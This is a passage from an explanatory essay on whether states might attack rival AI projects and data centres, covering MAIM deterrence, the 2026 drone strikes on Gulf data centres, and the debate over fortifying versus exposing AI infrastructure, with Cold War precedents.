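In his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark of Anthropic concluded from RAND's work that war over AI becomes more likely if leaders believe AI will be extremely powerful. People who warn governments about superintelligence may therefore also be giving them a reason to attack. Leaders still need to know the dangers, because otherwise they would have no reason to prepare safeguards or negotiate. But anyone who warns a government that a rival could soon dominate the world should say how uncertain that is, and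 what an attack could and couldn't prevent.

Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it can't compete in AI and so has less to lose if both sides attack data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja share this worry, and suggest that a country like Russia might even prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models.

An attack is also much easier to imagine once a war has begun for some other reason. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged another in Bahrain. Customers in the region lost some of their cloud services. The strikes show that data centres are hard to protect even from drones, and that an armed force already at war may be willing to attack them. They are not evidence that a state would start a war to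 stop an AI project, because the buildings were ordinary commercial data centres. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would have military reasons to attack data centres.

### Protecting data centres or leaving them exposed

Mazarr prefers making attacks pointless to threatening them. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will on everyone. He therefore wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and disperse and protect its data centres so that no first strike could succeed. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) likewise proposes making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Hatz reports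 that Seth Baum and colleagues, with the same aim, suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think each side should leave its largest AI projects open to attack, because a country that fortified them would seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. Delaney argues that someone who favours MAIM should therefore not want AI companies to reach the highest level of protection against foreign spies. Weaker protection is hard to reconcile with keeping dangerous models from terrorists, who may be able to use some of the same weaknesses.

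Both camps can find support in Cold War precedents. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the superpowers agreed to leave most of their cities undefended, so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war it started. But they kept protecting their own missiles in concrete silos and submarines, so that neither could hope to win by striking first. Which precedent applies depends on what a data centre is for. Protecting one built to win dominance makes a rival more afraid, but leaving one exposed is reckless if hospitals and banks depend on it. A large data centre can do both kinds of work in the same week, and a rival would have trouble telling from satellite images which it was doing.
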